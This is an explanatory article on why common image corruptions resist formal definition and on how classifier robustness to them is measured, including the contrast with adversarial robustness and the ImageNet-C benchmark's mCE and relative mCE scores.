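# Why common image corruptions are hard to define formally, and how robustness to them is judged instead

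## What a corruption is and what a claim of robustness says

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "frog" or "street sign". Current classifiers are mostly neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures, most of which are sharp, well lit and only lightly compressed. Cameras in use often produce worse pictures. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "common corruptions" for the visual distortions that non-ideal imaging conditions cause. A sensor adds noise in low light, a moving object blurs during the exposure, a lens focuses on the wrong plane, compression discards detail, or rain or snow obscures the view. People can usually still see what is in the picture, but networks lose accuracy, often by as much as 30 to 40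 per cent according to *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021). Many research groups therefore develop training methods intended to make classifiers robust to these corruptions.

### Images, corruptions and severity

A computer stores a colour image as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives a value between 0 and 1. An image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, is 32 pixels on a side and has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Images from the larger ImageNet collection are commonly used at 224 pixels on a side, which gives 150,528 values. A classifier is a function $f$ from arrays $x$ to labels $y$. In practice, it computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the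 highest score.

A corruption is a function $c$ from images to images that lowers the quality of a picture but leaves its subject recognisable. Gaussian noise is the easiest one to write down. *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on a network design with some resistance to noise, gives the standard recipe for each value $x_i$ in the array:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{clip}(x_i + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

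The computer draws a random amount $\varepsilon_i$ from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, adds it to the image's $i$-th value, and clips the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The strength of the corruption, called its severity, is set by $\sigma$. For full-size images, severities 1 to 5 use $\sigma$ values of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. At severity 3, a draw of +0.20 is slightly more than one standard deviation. It changes a mid-grey value of 0.50 to 0.70, and would raise a bright value of 0.90 to 1.10, which is clipped to 1.

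Other corruptions work differently. Shot noise, which arises because light reaches the sensor in discrete packets, grows with the pixel's brightness and leaves a black pixel black. Impulse noise turns a fraction of the values fully dark or fully bright, whatever they were before. The fraction is 3 per cent at severity 1 and 27 per cent at severity 5. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. These corruptions are all functions from images to images, but they have little other mathematical structure in common.

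The severity number is an index into a table of settings and has no unit. In yamle, a software library with an adapted copy of the usual corruption code, Gaussian noise at severity 5 means $\sigma = 0.38$ for large images but only 0.10 for images of 32 pixels or fewer, so the strongest noise on a small image is milder than severity 2 on a large one. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out that even within a single benchmark (a fixed set of test images with a scoring rule), severity 3 can mean very different amounts of distortion for different corruptions. They also show that two toolkits both have a function named "Gaussian blur", but its five levels differ between them.

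Because the subject must stay recognisable, a corruption is label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer for the picture doesn't change. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which black and white specks were added to a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo at severity 3. The bird is still easy to see, so the classifier was wrong when it changed its answer to "American egret". It is less certain that the label is preserved at severity 5, the top of the scale. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, leaves out that level because the damage often hides the object. A wrong answer on such a picture may be due more to the picture than to the network.

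### Augmentation, embeddings and cosine similarity

Augmentation randomly changes the training images to teach a classifier to ignore changes of that kind. It remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). For example, each time a photograph of a frog comes up in training, the program flips it left to right at random and cuts out a slightly different part of it. The label stays "frog" while the pixel values change, so the network cannot rely on the frog facing left or sitting in the middle. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes methods ranging from such cropping and flipping to more elaborate schemes. Mixup blends two training images, say 70 per cent frog and 30 per cent truck, and blends their labels in the same proportion. AugMix builds chains of several image operations.

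Augmentations and corruptions are the same kind of mathematical operation. For example, people call Gaussian noise an augmentation when they add it to training images and a corruption when they add it to test images.

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents an image in one of a network's last layers. The cockatoo classifier is built on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with text from the web. The version that Zhang and colleagues used turns every picture into 512 numbers. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists, so one way to study a corruption is to pass the clean picture and its corrupted copy through the same network and measure how far apart the two embeddings are.

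The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows starting from zero. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, for example, use it to compare chest X-rays with noisy or brightened copies. For a clean embedding $z$ and a corrupted one $\tilde{z}$ the formula is

$$\cos(z, \tilde{z}) = \frac{z \cdot \tilde{z}}{\|z\| \, \|\tilde{z}\|}$$

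The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two embeddings, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. In an example with only two numbers per image, if the clean embedding is (3, 4) and the corrupted one is (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A corrupted embedding of (6, 8) would score exactly 1, because it points the same way as the clean one and differs only in length. An embedding at a right angle, such as (−4, 3), scores 0, and one pointing the opposite way scores −1. Because the calculation uses no labels, it can be run on unlabelled pictures, but a high value does not guarantee a correct answer.

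### Corruption robustness: an average

The definition that most of the field uses comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of clean images with their correct labels, and let $C$ be a set of corruption functions. The corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big(\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big)$$

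The inner part is ordinary accuracy, measured after applying the corruption $c$ to every image. The outer part averages these accuracies over all the corruptions in $C$, with weights that Hendrycks and Dietterich intend to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world.

The weights can decide which of two classifiers scores higher. Suppose $C$ contains only fog and noise. Classifier A labels 80 per cent of foggy pictures and 50 per cent of noisy ones correctly, while classifier B labels 70 per cent of each correctly. If nine in ten corrupted pictures are foggy, A scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 per cent and B scores 70. If fog and noise are equally common, A scores 65 per cent and B still scores 70.

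Wang and colleagues restate the definition and add that the training distribution contains none of the corruptions in $C$. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021), which applies the definition to video, also considers corruptions that the model has not seen in training. The condition matters because training on particular corruptions fails to generalise to unseen ones, a result that *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* cites from earlier work. If a model was trained on noisy pictures, good accuracy on noisy test pictures is weak evidence that it will be accurate on foggy ones.

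### Adversarial robustness: a worst case

"Robustness" also has an older and stricter meaning in machine learning. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that someone has computed in order to make a particular classifier fail. To say what "small" means, researchers measure the change $\delta$, the list of differences between the new pixel values and the old ones, with an $\ell_p$ norm:

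$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest single difference counts for more, and $\ell_\infty$ is that largest difference. A change of 0.03 to one value and 0.04 to another, with the rest untouched, has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.05 and an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.04. The $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an image is the set of all images within distance $\epsilon$ of it. The public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, about 0.03, for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

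A classifier counts as correct on a picture only if it gives the right label everywhere in the ball:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\big)$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich write the same idea as a minimum over $\delta$ of the classifier's accuracy. Taken literally, their formula uses one $\delta$ for all pictures, whereas the version above, which Croce and colleagues use, allows a different one for each picture. In both versions, the worst perturbation in the ball determines the result. Computing this accuracy exactly is generally intractable, so evaluators run strong attacks and report the share of pictures still classified correctly, which is an upper bound on the true figure. Corruption robustness involves no attacker, so once the corruptions are fixed, evaluators apply them to the test pictures and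 measure the classifier's accuracy directly.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) defines both corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in terms of the error set, the set of all images that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside the error set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies further than $\epsilon$ from the error set. A classifier can have high corruption robustness and low adversarial robustness if its errors are rare but lie close to most clean images.

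Enlarging the ball to cover corruptions also takes in changes that alter the correct answer. Even the mildest standard Gaussian noise for CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 0.04$, moves a picture of 3,072 values by roughly 0.04 × √3072 ≈ 2.2 in $\ell_2$ distance, more than four times the usual radius. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with large balls using a photograph of a rose hip and four altered versions, all at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 240/255, close to the maximum possible. The versions altered by Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change of saturation still show a rose hip, but the fourth shows something else. A classifier that returned "rose hip" throughout a ball of that size would be wrong about the fourth picture.

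Training against small perturbations also does not reliably help with corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that standard $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed to fool it, can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with fog or altered contrast. Two earlier studies had reported improvements on other datasets. Because the evidence is mixed, a good adversarial score is not enough to predict how well a classifier will handle corruptions such as fog.

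### The claim to be judged

In the adversarial formula, choosing $p$ and $\epsilon$ fixes the set of allowed changes, but the corruption formula also requires a set $C$ and weights that nobody has. Drenkow and colleagues found that clear formal definitions of robustness were lacking outside the adversarial case, and they note that the true distribution of imaging conditions cannot be known in most situations. It also varies from place to place. For example, snow is rare for a camera in Florida or Egypt. For $C$, Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 types of corruption at five severities each, which became the ImageNet-C benchmark. They called these corruptions "common" because they judged them frequent in natural images. The usual corruption accuracy is a plain average over types and severities, a convention that gives the heaviest frost the same weight as the lightest JPEG compression and isn't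 based on measurements of how often either occurs.

Suppose an engineer choosing an image classifier for outdoor cameras has to judge a claim that a new training method makes classifiers robust to common corruptions. Such claims are routine. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) train on computer-generated images repainted in the style of other pictures. They report "state-of-the-art corruption robustness", with 93.54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. They also report 74.9 per cent on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100 and 50.86 per cent on that of TinyImageNet, two collections with many more labels.

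Each figure is a reliable measure of accuracy on a fixed collection of files. The engineer needs the average accuracy over the corruptions that will occur in the cameras' images, weighted by how often each occurs, and some of those corruptions may not be in any benchmark. To estimate that average from the reported figure, the engineer has to assume that accuracy on the chosen corruptions predicts accuracy on the rest of $C$. Without a description of $C$, the engineer can't compute how much of it the chosen corruptions cover.

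## Why the set of plausible corruptions has no formal definition

A formal definition of the set $C$ would let evaluators test whether any change to any picture belongs to $C$. It would also give them a procedure that can produce every member, so that they could run their models on examples, and a probability for each member, because corruption robustness is an average weighted by these probabilities.

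A program can easily test whether an image is in the $\ell_p$ ball used in adversarial research. It subtracts the original image and computes the norm of the difference. It can also easily generate a member by drawing a random perturbation and shrinking it until it fits. No probabilities are needed, because robustness is judged only by the worst member of the ball.

Nothing comparable exists for common corruptions. In *PRIME*, a 2021 paper on training with random image transformations, Modas, Rade and colleagues call the problem of building robust classifiers "per se ill-defined" because there is no formal description of all possible common corruptions. Drenkow and colleagues noted the same lack after analysing 53 studies from a search covering January 2012 to July 2021. The most relevant definition they found was Hendrycks and Dietterich's average, which takes the set of corruptions $C$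 as given. The partial definitions in these studies left open which corruptions count as valid and how much their severity and likelihood should matter.

A formal definition may still be possible, since perhaps nobody has yet done the work. Some obstacles are practical, and better measurements or more computing would reduce them. Others are matters of principle and will remain as long as the aim is to describe every corruption for every camera.

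### Three meanings of "plausible"

A plausible corruption can mean one that is physically possible, one that is frequent, or one that preserves the label, and researchers easily switch between these meanings. Modas and colleagues first describe common corruptions in terms of what is possible, as all the distortions that can happen to a natural image while someone takes, stores or processes it. They then add that people generally use the term for changes that preserve the picture's meaning. The word "common" also suggests frequency.

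The meanings come apart in simple cases. Take a camera that reads speed signs in a seaside town:

| Change to the picture | Can the camera produce it? | Is it frequent there? | Can people still read the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thin film of volcanic ash on the lens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sea fog that hides the sign | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every colour replaced by its negative | Only through a fault | No | Yes |

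Even some standard test corruptions are not physically possible in the strict sense. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a function cannot reproduce this from the flat picture alone. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a pair of benchmarks for locating objects and regions in pictures, therefore distinguishes "2D" corruptions from "3D" ones, which also use the depth of the scene. Where depth measurements are missing, the 3D corruptions use synthetic values. The resulting pictures look more realistic than the 2D versions, but they are not necessarily pictures a camera could have taken.

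The engineer from the earlier example needs to test on corruptions that are frequent at the site and leave the subject recognisable. A safety assessor would also want to test on rare ones, such as volcanic ash, if a mistake in those conditions could kill someone. Good accuracy on colour negatives doesn't help either of them much, even though inverting the colours preserves the label.

### Membership depends on the correct answer

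Write $h(x)$ for the correct label of a picture $x$. A corruption $c$ preserves the label of $x$ if

$$h(c(x)) = h(x)$$

A program that checks this condition for every picture and every change needs $h$, which is the same function the classifier is supposed to learn. *CV-HAZOP*, a 2015 paper by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues on test data for computer vision, describes the same difficulty. A camera with 640 × 480 pixels and 256 grey levels can produce about $10^{739811}$ different images. That is too many to test, so it makes sense to sort them into classes and test one image from each. But the researchers saw no obvious way to describe mathematically a class such as all the images that show a tree.

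In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a distance between pictures aligned with the labels if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance could classify every new picture correctly by keeping one labelled picture of each class and giving the new picture the label of the nearest one. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could construct an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two pictures with the same label and 1 otherwise.

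Alignment is a strong requirement because a photograph of a frog must be closer to every other frog photograph than to any photograph of a toad, whereas a corruption only relates a picture to its own damaged copy. The circularity is still an obstacle in principle to defining the whole set of plausible corruptions. A membership test for that set would have to cover every conceivable change, including one that turns a photograph into an entirely different one, so it could be used to tell whether any two pictures share a label. The circularity is much less of a problem for a narrow family of corruptions. An evaluator can look at a few hundred JPEG files at a moderate quality setting, see that the subjects are all recognisable, and reasonably trust the rest without having solved image classification.

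People can also stand in for $h$. The clean test picture already has a label, and a person can look at the corrupted copy and say whether it still applies. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) stresses that such human studies are important when the true label becomes ambiguous and no algorithm can infer it. These judgments cover only the pictures people were shown and don't provide a formula for deciding whether the label still applies to other pictures.

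Whether a corruption preserves the correct answer also depends on the question. If a blur makes a cockatoo indistinguishable from an egret, the picture can still be labelled "bird" but no longer "sulphur-crested cockatoo". *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a study of models that take both pictures and text, uses Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression from a standard list of 15 corruptions. It excludes motion blur and zoom blur because they may change what a picture means. For instance, motion blur can change the correct answer to the question of whether a car is parked.

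### Pixel distance does not separate safe from unsafe changes

An evaluator might try to avoid the question of labels by limiting how far a picture may move. Suppose a colour photograph of a speed sign measures 224 × 224 pixels, and someone brightens it by adding 0.2 to each of its 150,528 values. If no value reaches the upper limit of 1, the $\ell_2$ distance is

$$0.2 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 77.6$$

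The sign still reads 30. Now suppose that someone instead repaints a patch of 20 × 20 pixels so that the 3 becomes an 8. The patch holds 1,200 values, and none can change by more than 1, so the distance is at most

$$\sqrt{1{,}200} \approx 34.6$$

The second picture shows a different speed limit, but it is less than half as far from the original as the first. Any $\ell_2$ ball around the original that includes the brightened picture therefore also includes the altered sign.

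Changing the norm causes the same problem with other corruptions. In $\ell_\infty$ distance, the brightening measures only 0.2 and the repainting may come close to 1, so a small enough ball would include the first and exclude the second. But impulse noise sets some values to 0 or 1, so its $\ell_\infty$ distance can also be close to 1, even at severity 1, where 97 per cent of the values are unchanged. A ball that excludes the altered sign excludes this harmless noise too. The rose hip pictures of Muthukumar and colleagues show the same failure in photographs.

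Tramèr and colleagues found that replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph changed the image by 19 in $\ell_2$ distance, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry in another changed it by 22. The mildest standard Gaussian noise changes a 224 × 224 pixel image by more than either, about 0.08 × √150,528 ≈ 31. In a small image of a handwritten 3, changing 20 pixels was enough to make a 5.

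Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model built around such a distance. It had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 per cent of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 in each pixel could alter its correct answer. The researchers then made changes within this limit that were meant to make human readers see a different digit. The model's answers matched the readers' in 60 per cent of cases when a program made the changes, and in 12 per cent when the researchers made them by hand. The guarantee was sound, but it also kept the model's answer the same for pictures whose correct answer had changed.

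No choice of radius solves this problem for pixel norms. A distance that a neural network computes from its own features can work better, but it reflects the network's mistakes, and Muthukumar and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks work on these distances too. They instead propose measuring whether a change points towards images of another class, but the exact form of this measure again requires the true labels of all images. An evaluator can also avoid distances and define corruptions by how they arise, for example as all rotations of up to ten degrees. The failure of pixel distance therefore rules out one way of defining $C$, though it is the way that made the adversarial problem simple to define.

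### The point where the subject disappears

As noise or blur increases, a picture gradually becomes unrecognisable, and there is no mathematically defined point at which its subject is lost. Modas and colleagues set the maximum strength of their training transformations by looking at the results because, they explain, it is not simple to measure whether meaning is preserved. *SwordBench* set a limit by leaving out severity 5 of ImageNet-C.

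Where the line falls can change a score a lot. Suppose a classifier is right on 90, 80, 70, 55 and 30 per cent of pictures at severities 1 to 5. Its average accuracy is 65 per cent with severity 5 included and almost 74 per cent without it.

*SnapBench* (2026), a benchmark for searches that start from a phone photograph and a question, checked whether people could still identify the target in damaged pictures. They looked at 750 pictures at the highest of three severities, about 50 for each of 15 kinds of damage. For five kinds (mosaic, watermark, low light, downscaling and cropping), they could identify the target in only 10 per cent of pictures. The researchers concluded that at this severity these tests mostly measured whether anyone could answer, rather than how robust the models were. The main results come from milder severities or averages across severities, so the check did not overturn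 them, but a reader who saw only the scores at the highest severity would have blamed the models for errors caused by the loss of the target.

Measurements of image quality do not find the line either. Zhang and colleagues set the levels of their own corruptions with the help of the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1 its formula is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}\Big)$$

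where $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $n$ the number of values. Higher figures mean less damage. They aimed for about 25 decibels at severity 1 and 12 to 14 at severity 5, and used a second measure, of structural similarity, alongside it. Even so, they found that their corruptions at severity 5 were often harsher than the standard ones at the same level. The formula suggests one reason: PSNR is the $\ell_2$ distance in another unit. It gives the brightened speed sign 14 decibels, the score of a badly damaged picture, and gives the sign with the false number at least 21.

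The boundary is inherently blurred, but a convention can settle it well enough for testing. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed when more than 70 per cent of their human labellers agreed on the same new label. A threshold of 50 or 90 per cent would give a slightly different set. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) goes further and derives its requirements for vision software from what people can recognise.

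### The sources are open-ended

Drenkow and colleagues group corruptions by where they arise between the scene and the image file, using the categories environment, sensor and rendering. Environmental corruptions come from weather, poor lighting, glare and objects blocking the view. The sensor, in which they include the lens and the camera's movement, introduces noise, blur and distorted colours. Rendering covers any later changes to the image, such as compression or filtering. Of the studies they reviewed, 25 concentrated on sensor corruptions, nine on the environment and seven on rendering, while 13 combined all three.

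Becker and colleagues add a fourth source, for faults in transmission and in the camera's electronics. They cross the four sources with eleven kinds of visible effect to get twelve groups that cover the main families in use. When a corruption fits more than one group, they assign it by convention, and they do not claim that theirs is the only correct arrangement. They leave out most combinations of corruptions.

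Researchers keep finding new plausible corruptions. Seven years after ImageNet-C, Zhang and colleagues added six sensor and transmission failures that it does not cover. One imitates dead pixels by giving each pixel a 1 per cent chance of being dead at severity 1 and a 22 per cent chance at severity 5.

The most methodical attempt at a complete list borrowed a procedure from safety engineering. In hazard and operability analysis, developed in the chemical industry, experts go through a plant part by part and ask what could deviate from the plan. Zendel and colleagues applied this procedure to computer vision. They split the path from light source to algorithm into seven locations, described these by 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the air, and combined each parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, an expert applying "less" to the density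 of the air would consider a medium thinner than expected. The 884 combinations led to 947 distinct entries. In a summary for *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year, and they invite the community to extend the list.

This list is useful for finding what a test set has missed, but it does not define $C$, because its entries are descriptions in words and one entry can correspond to many different functions on images. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* counts 1,470 entries in the list, selects 954 as relevant to changes in the image, and builds eight transformations. The procedure also cannot show that the list is complete, because it relies on guide words to prompt the experts' imagination.

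Corruptions also occur together. A camera on a wet night may record rain, noise and motion blur in one picture and then compress it. If an evaluator applies three different ImageNet-C types in sequence, each at any of five severities, the number of cases is

$$15 \times 14 \times 13 \times 5^3 = 341{,}250$$

Running all these sequences on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 17 billion classifications, compared with 3.75 million for the usual 75 cases with a single corruption. Order also matters, because a blur that averages each value with its eight neighbours reduces earlier noise with $\sigma = 0.18$ to about 0.06, while noise added after the blur keeps its full strength. The count includes some physically odd sequences, such as compression followed by fog, but it also leaves out intermediate severities and every corruption outside the 15 types. *Engineering problems in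 machine learning systems* (2019) describes the same combinatorial explosion in the systematic testing of vision software.

The large number of combinations is a practical obstacle, but an evaluator who wants an average can largely remove it by sampling. With 10,000 independent random draws of a picture and a sequence, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true average, however many sequences there are. But sampling requires a complete list of ingredients and the probability of each combination. The list is the harder part in principle, because future lenses, sensors and image software will produce distortions that nobody can include today.

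### The frequencies depend on the place

Drenkow and colleagues propose, as a starting point for a better definition, that a corrupted image is one that results from unlikely conditions in the environment, the sensor or the rendering. Snow would then count as a corruption in Florida but perhaps not in a town where it lies all winter.

Defining corruptions as unlikely conditions fits poorly with the word "common", which Hendrycks and Dietterich use to mean "frequent". *Know What You do not Know* picked JPEG compression as the most realistic type because compressed images are everywhere, but light compression is then so likely that it hardly counts as a corruption under this definition. The definition also depends on the unit of measurement. For a continuous quantity such as rainfall, an "unlikely" value is one with a low probability density, and a density of 0.01 per millimetre an hour is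 the same as 0.254 per inch an hour. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would therefore make the same rainfall unlikely in millimetres but not in inches. One could avoid this by defining the unlikely range as, say, the heaviest 1 per cent of rainfall, but somebody would still have to choose the percentage and the place.

Someone could measure how often each corruption affects a particular camera, so the obstacle there is practical. But the term "common corruptions" doesn't specify a camera or place, so there is no single distribution to measure. A worldwide average would mostly reflect the most numerous types of camera, and would be of little use to an engineer working on a roadside camera in a seaside town.

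### One camera and one task

An engineer may not need a definition that covers every camera, and the set of plausible corruptions could perhaps be fully defined for one camera with one job. The lens, sensor and compression settings are known, weather records exist, and a few people can judge which pictures are still readable.

Engineers of automated vehicles already specify the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate, and the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to do so. A manufacturer describes the roads, the other traffic and the environment, including rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles and illumination. The boundaries must be objective, and the developer must check how much of the specification the test scenarios cover. This provides something close to a test of whether a given condition falls within the stated range.

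According to ISO, in all practical cases the specification "will not be exhaustive enough" to cover everything in the place where the vehicle will drive. The vehicle therefore also needs a way to detect that it has left the specified conditions and a safe manoeuvre to carry out when it does. A sign-reading camera could similarly give no answer in unfamiliar conditions, provided that it can recognise them. The specification also describes the world rather than the image. The same rain produces different pictures depending on drop size, street lighting, exposure time and the lens, so a range of rainfall does not by itself define a set of functions on images.

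*AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, ties corruptions more directly to the image. For each corruption, it specifies a measurable property of the picture that must change steadily across three severities, and it checks this using the property's average over 20 fixed photographs. It also fixes the random choices, so the generator is exact for this one task and anyone can regenerate identical test files.

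A measured property such as contrast does not determine how difficult a picture is. Smoke haze and dust haze leave almost the same contrast at every severity (0.0475 and 0.0489 at the highest) and have similar optical depth, a measure of how much light the haze blocks. But on one collection of photographs, a detector found 39.1 per cent of the people under one haze and 5.8 per cent under the other. Specifying only "haze down to a contrast of 0.05" would not distinguish the two. The evaluator has to specify the mechanism as well, which requires having thought of both smoke and dust.

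Rare conditions are hard to measure even at a single site. A camera that takes one picture a minute records 525,600 a year. A condition that affects one picture in 10,000 will appear in about 53 of them. Those pictures might all come from the same hailstorm, and one storm is too little data to estimate how often such storms occur or how much they vary. The camera also changes when someone replaces the lens or a software update alters the compression.

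The engineer is therefore right that, at a named site, people can settle which pictures are readable, records can supply the frequencies of ordinary weather, and the equipment limits the possible distortions. This supports a claim such as "95 per cent accuracy on this camera, in rain and fog up to these strengths", but not a claim about all the conditions that the camera will meet. It also gives little support to claims in research papers of robustness to common corruptions in general, because those papers specify no camera, place or frequencies to check the claims against.

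## Choosing test corruptions and measuring accuracy on them

Nobody can list every plausible corruption or weight each one by how often it occurs, so researchers choose some corruptions, apply them to labelled images and count the classifier's mistakes. The best-known test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019.

### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, in four groups, to the ImageNet validation photographs. The noise group has Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The blur group has defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur (which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject). The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital group has contrast changes, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted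 versions.

Some corruptions also vary randomly within a severity level; fog, for example, has a different pattern in each picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the corrupted pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even those in the Gaussian noise set are also slightly compressed.

Researchers are not supposed to train the classifier on any of the 15 corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that doing so would make them overestimate the model's robustness, and ask anyone who does it to say so clearly. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and the usual cropping and mirroring. They also supply four extra types for tuning a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

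### From 75 error rates to one number

Some corruptions make classification much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_c^f$ be the share of pictures that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{E_c^f}{E_c^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

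and researchers usually give it as a percentage. A value of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and a lower value is better. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. The table shows the figures published in 2019 for ResNet-50, a standard network that later studies often use as their starting point.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error rate, averaged over severities (%) | ResNet-50's corruption error (%) |
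|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82.6 | 89 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 |

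The 15 values in the last column add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding the values.

Multiplying the two columns gives ResNet-50's actual error rates, which range from about 32 per cent for brightness (0.57 × 56.5) to about 77 per cent for impulse noise (0.83 × 92.3). Their average is about 61 per cent, which differs from the mCE of 76.7 because mCE is not the percentage of pictures the model gets wrong. ResNet-50's corruption accuracy is therefore about 39 per cent, compared with 76 per cent on the clean photographs.

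Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much weight each corruption gets in the mCE. If a new model makes one percentage point fewer errors under brightness, its corruption error there falls by 1/0.565, or about 1.8 points. The same improvement under impulse noise lowers the corruption error by only about 1.1 points. The mCE therefore gives brightness about 1.6 times the weight of impulse noise because AlexNet made fewer errors under it. This weighting does not depend on how often either corruption occurs in a camera's pictures.

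### Why relative mCE can give a different ranking

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on all pictures, clean ones included. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measure how much the errors increase when the pictures are corrupted:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f = \frac{E_c^f - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^f}{E_c^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 types. ResNet-50 has a slightly worse relative mCE than ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same design (105.0 against 103.9), even though its mCE is better (76.7 against 84.7).

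JPEG compression shows how this happens. ResNet-18 gets 30.2 per cent of clean pictures wrong and about 51.6 per cent of compressed ones, an increase of 21.4 points. ResNet-50 goes from 23.9 to about 46.7 per cent, an increase of 22.8 points. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of picture, but compression raises its error rate by more. AlexNet's increase is 17.2 points, so both networks score well above 100 on relative corruption error for this type.

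An engineer choosing a classifier for outdoor cameras cares about the number of mistakes on corrupted pictures, so ResNet-50 is the better of these two. A researcher who wants to know whether a method adds robustness beyond general accuracy needs something like the relative measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from that measure that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Other designs did improve it. DenseNet-121, for example, makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6 per cent) but has a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

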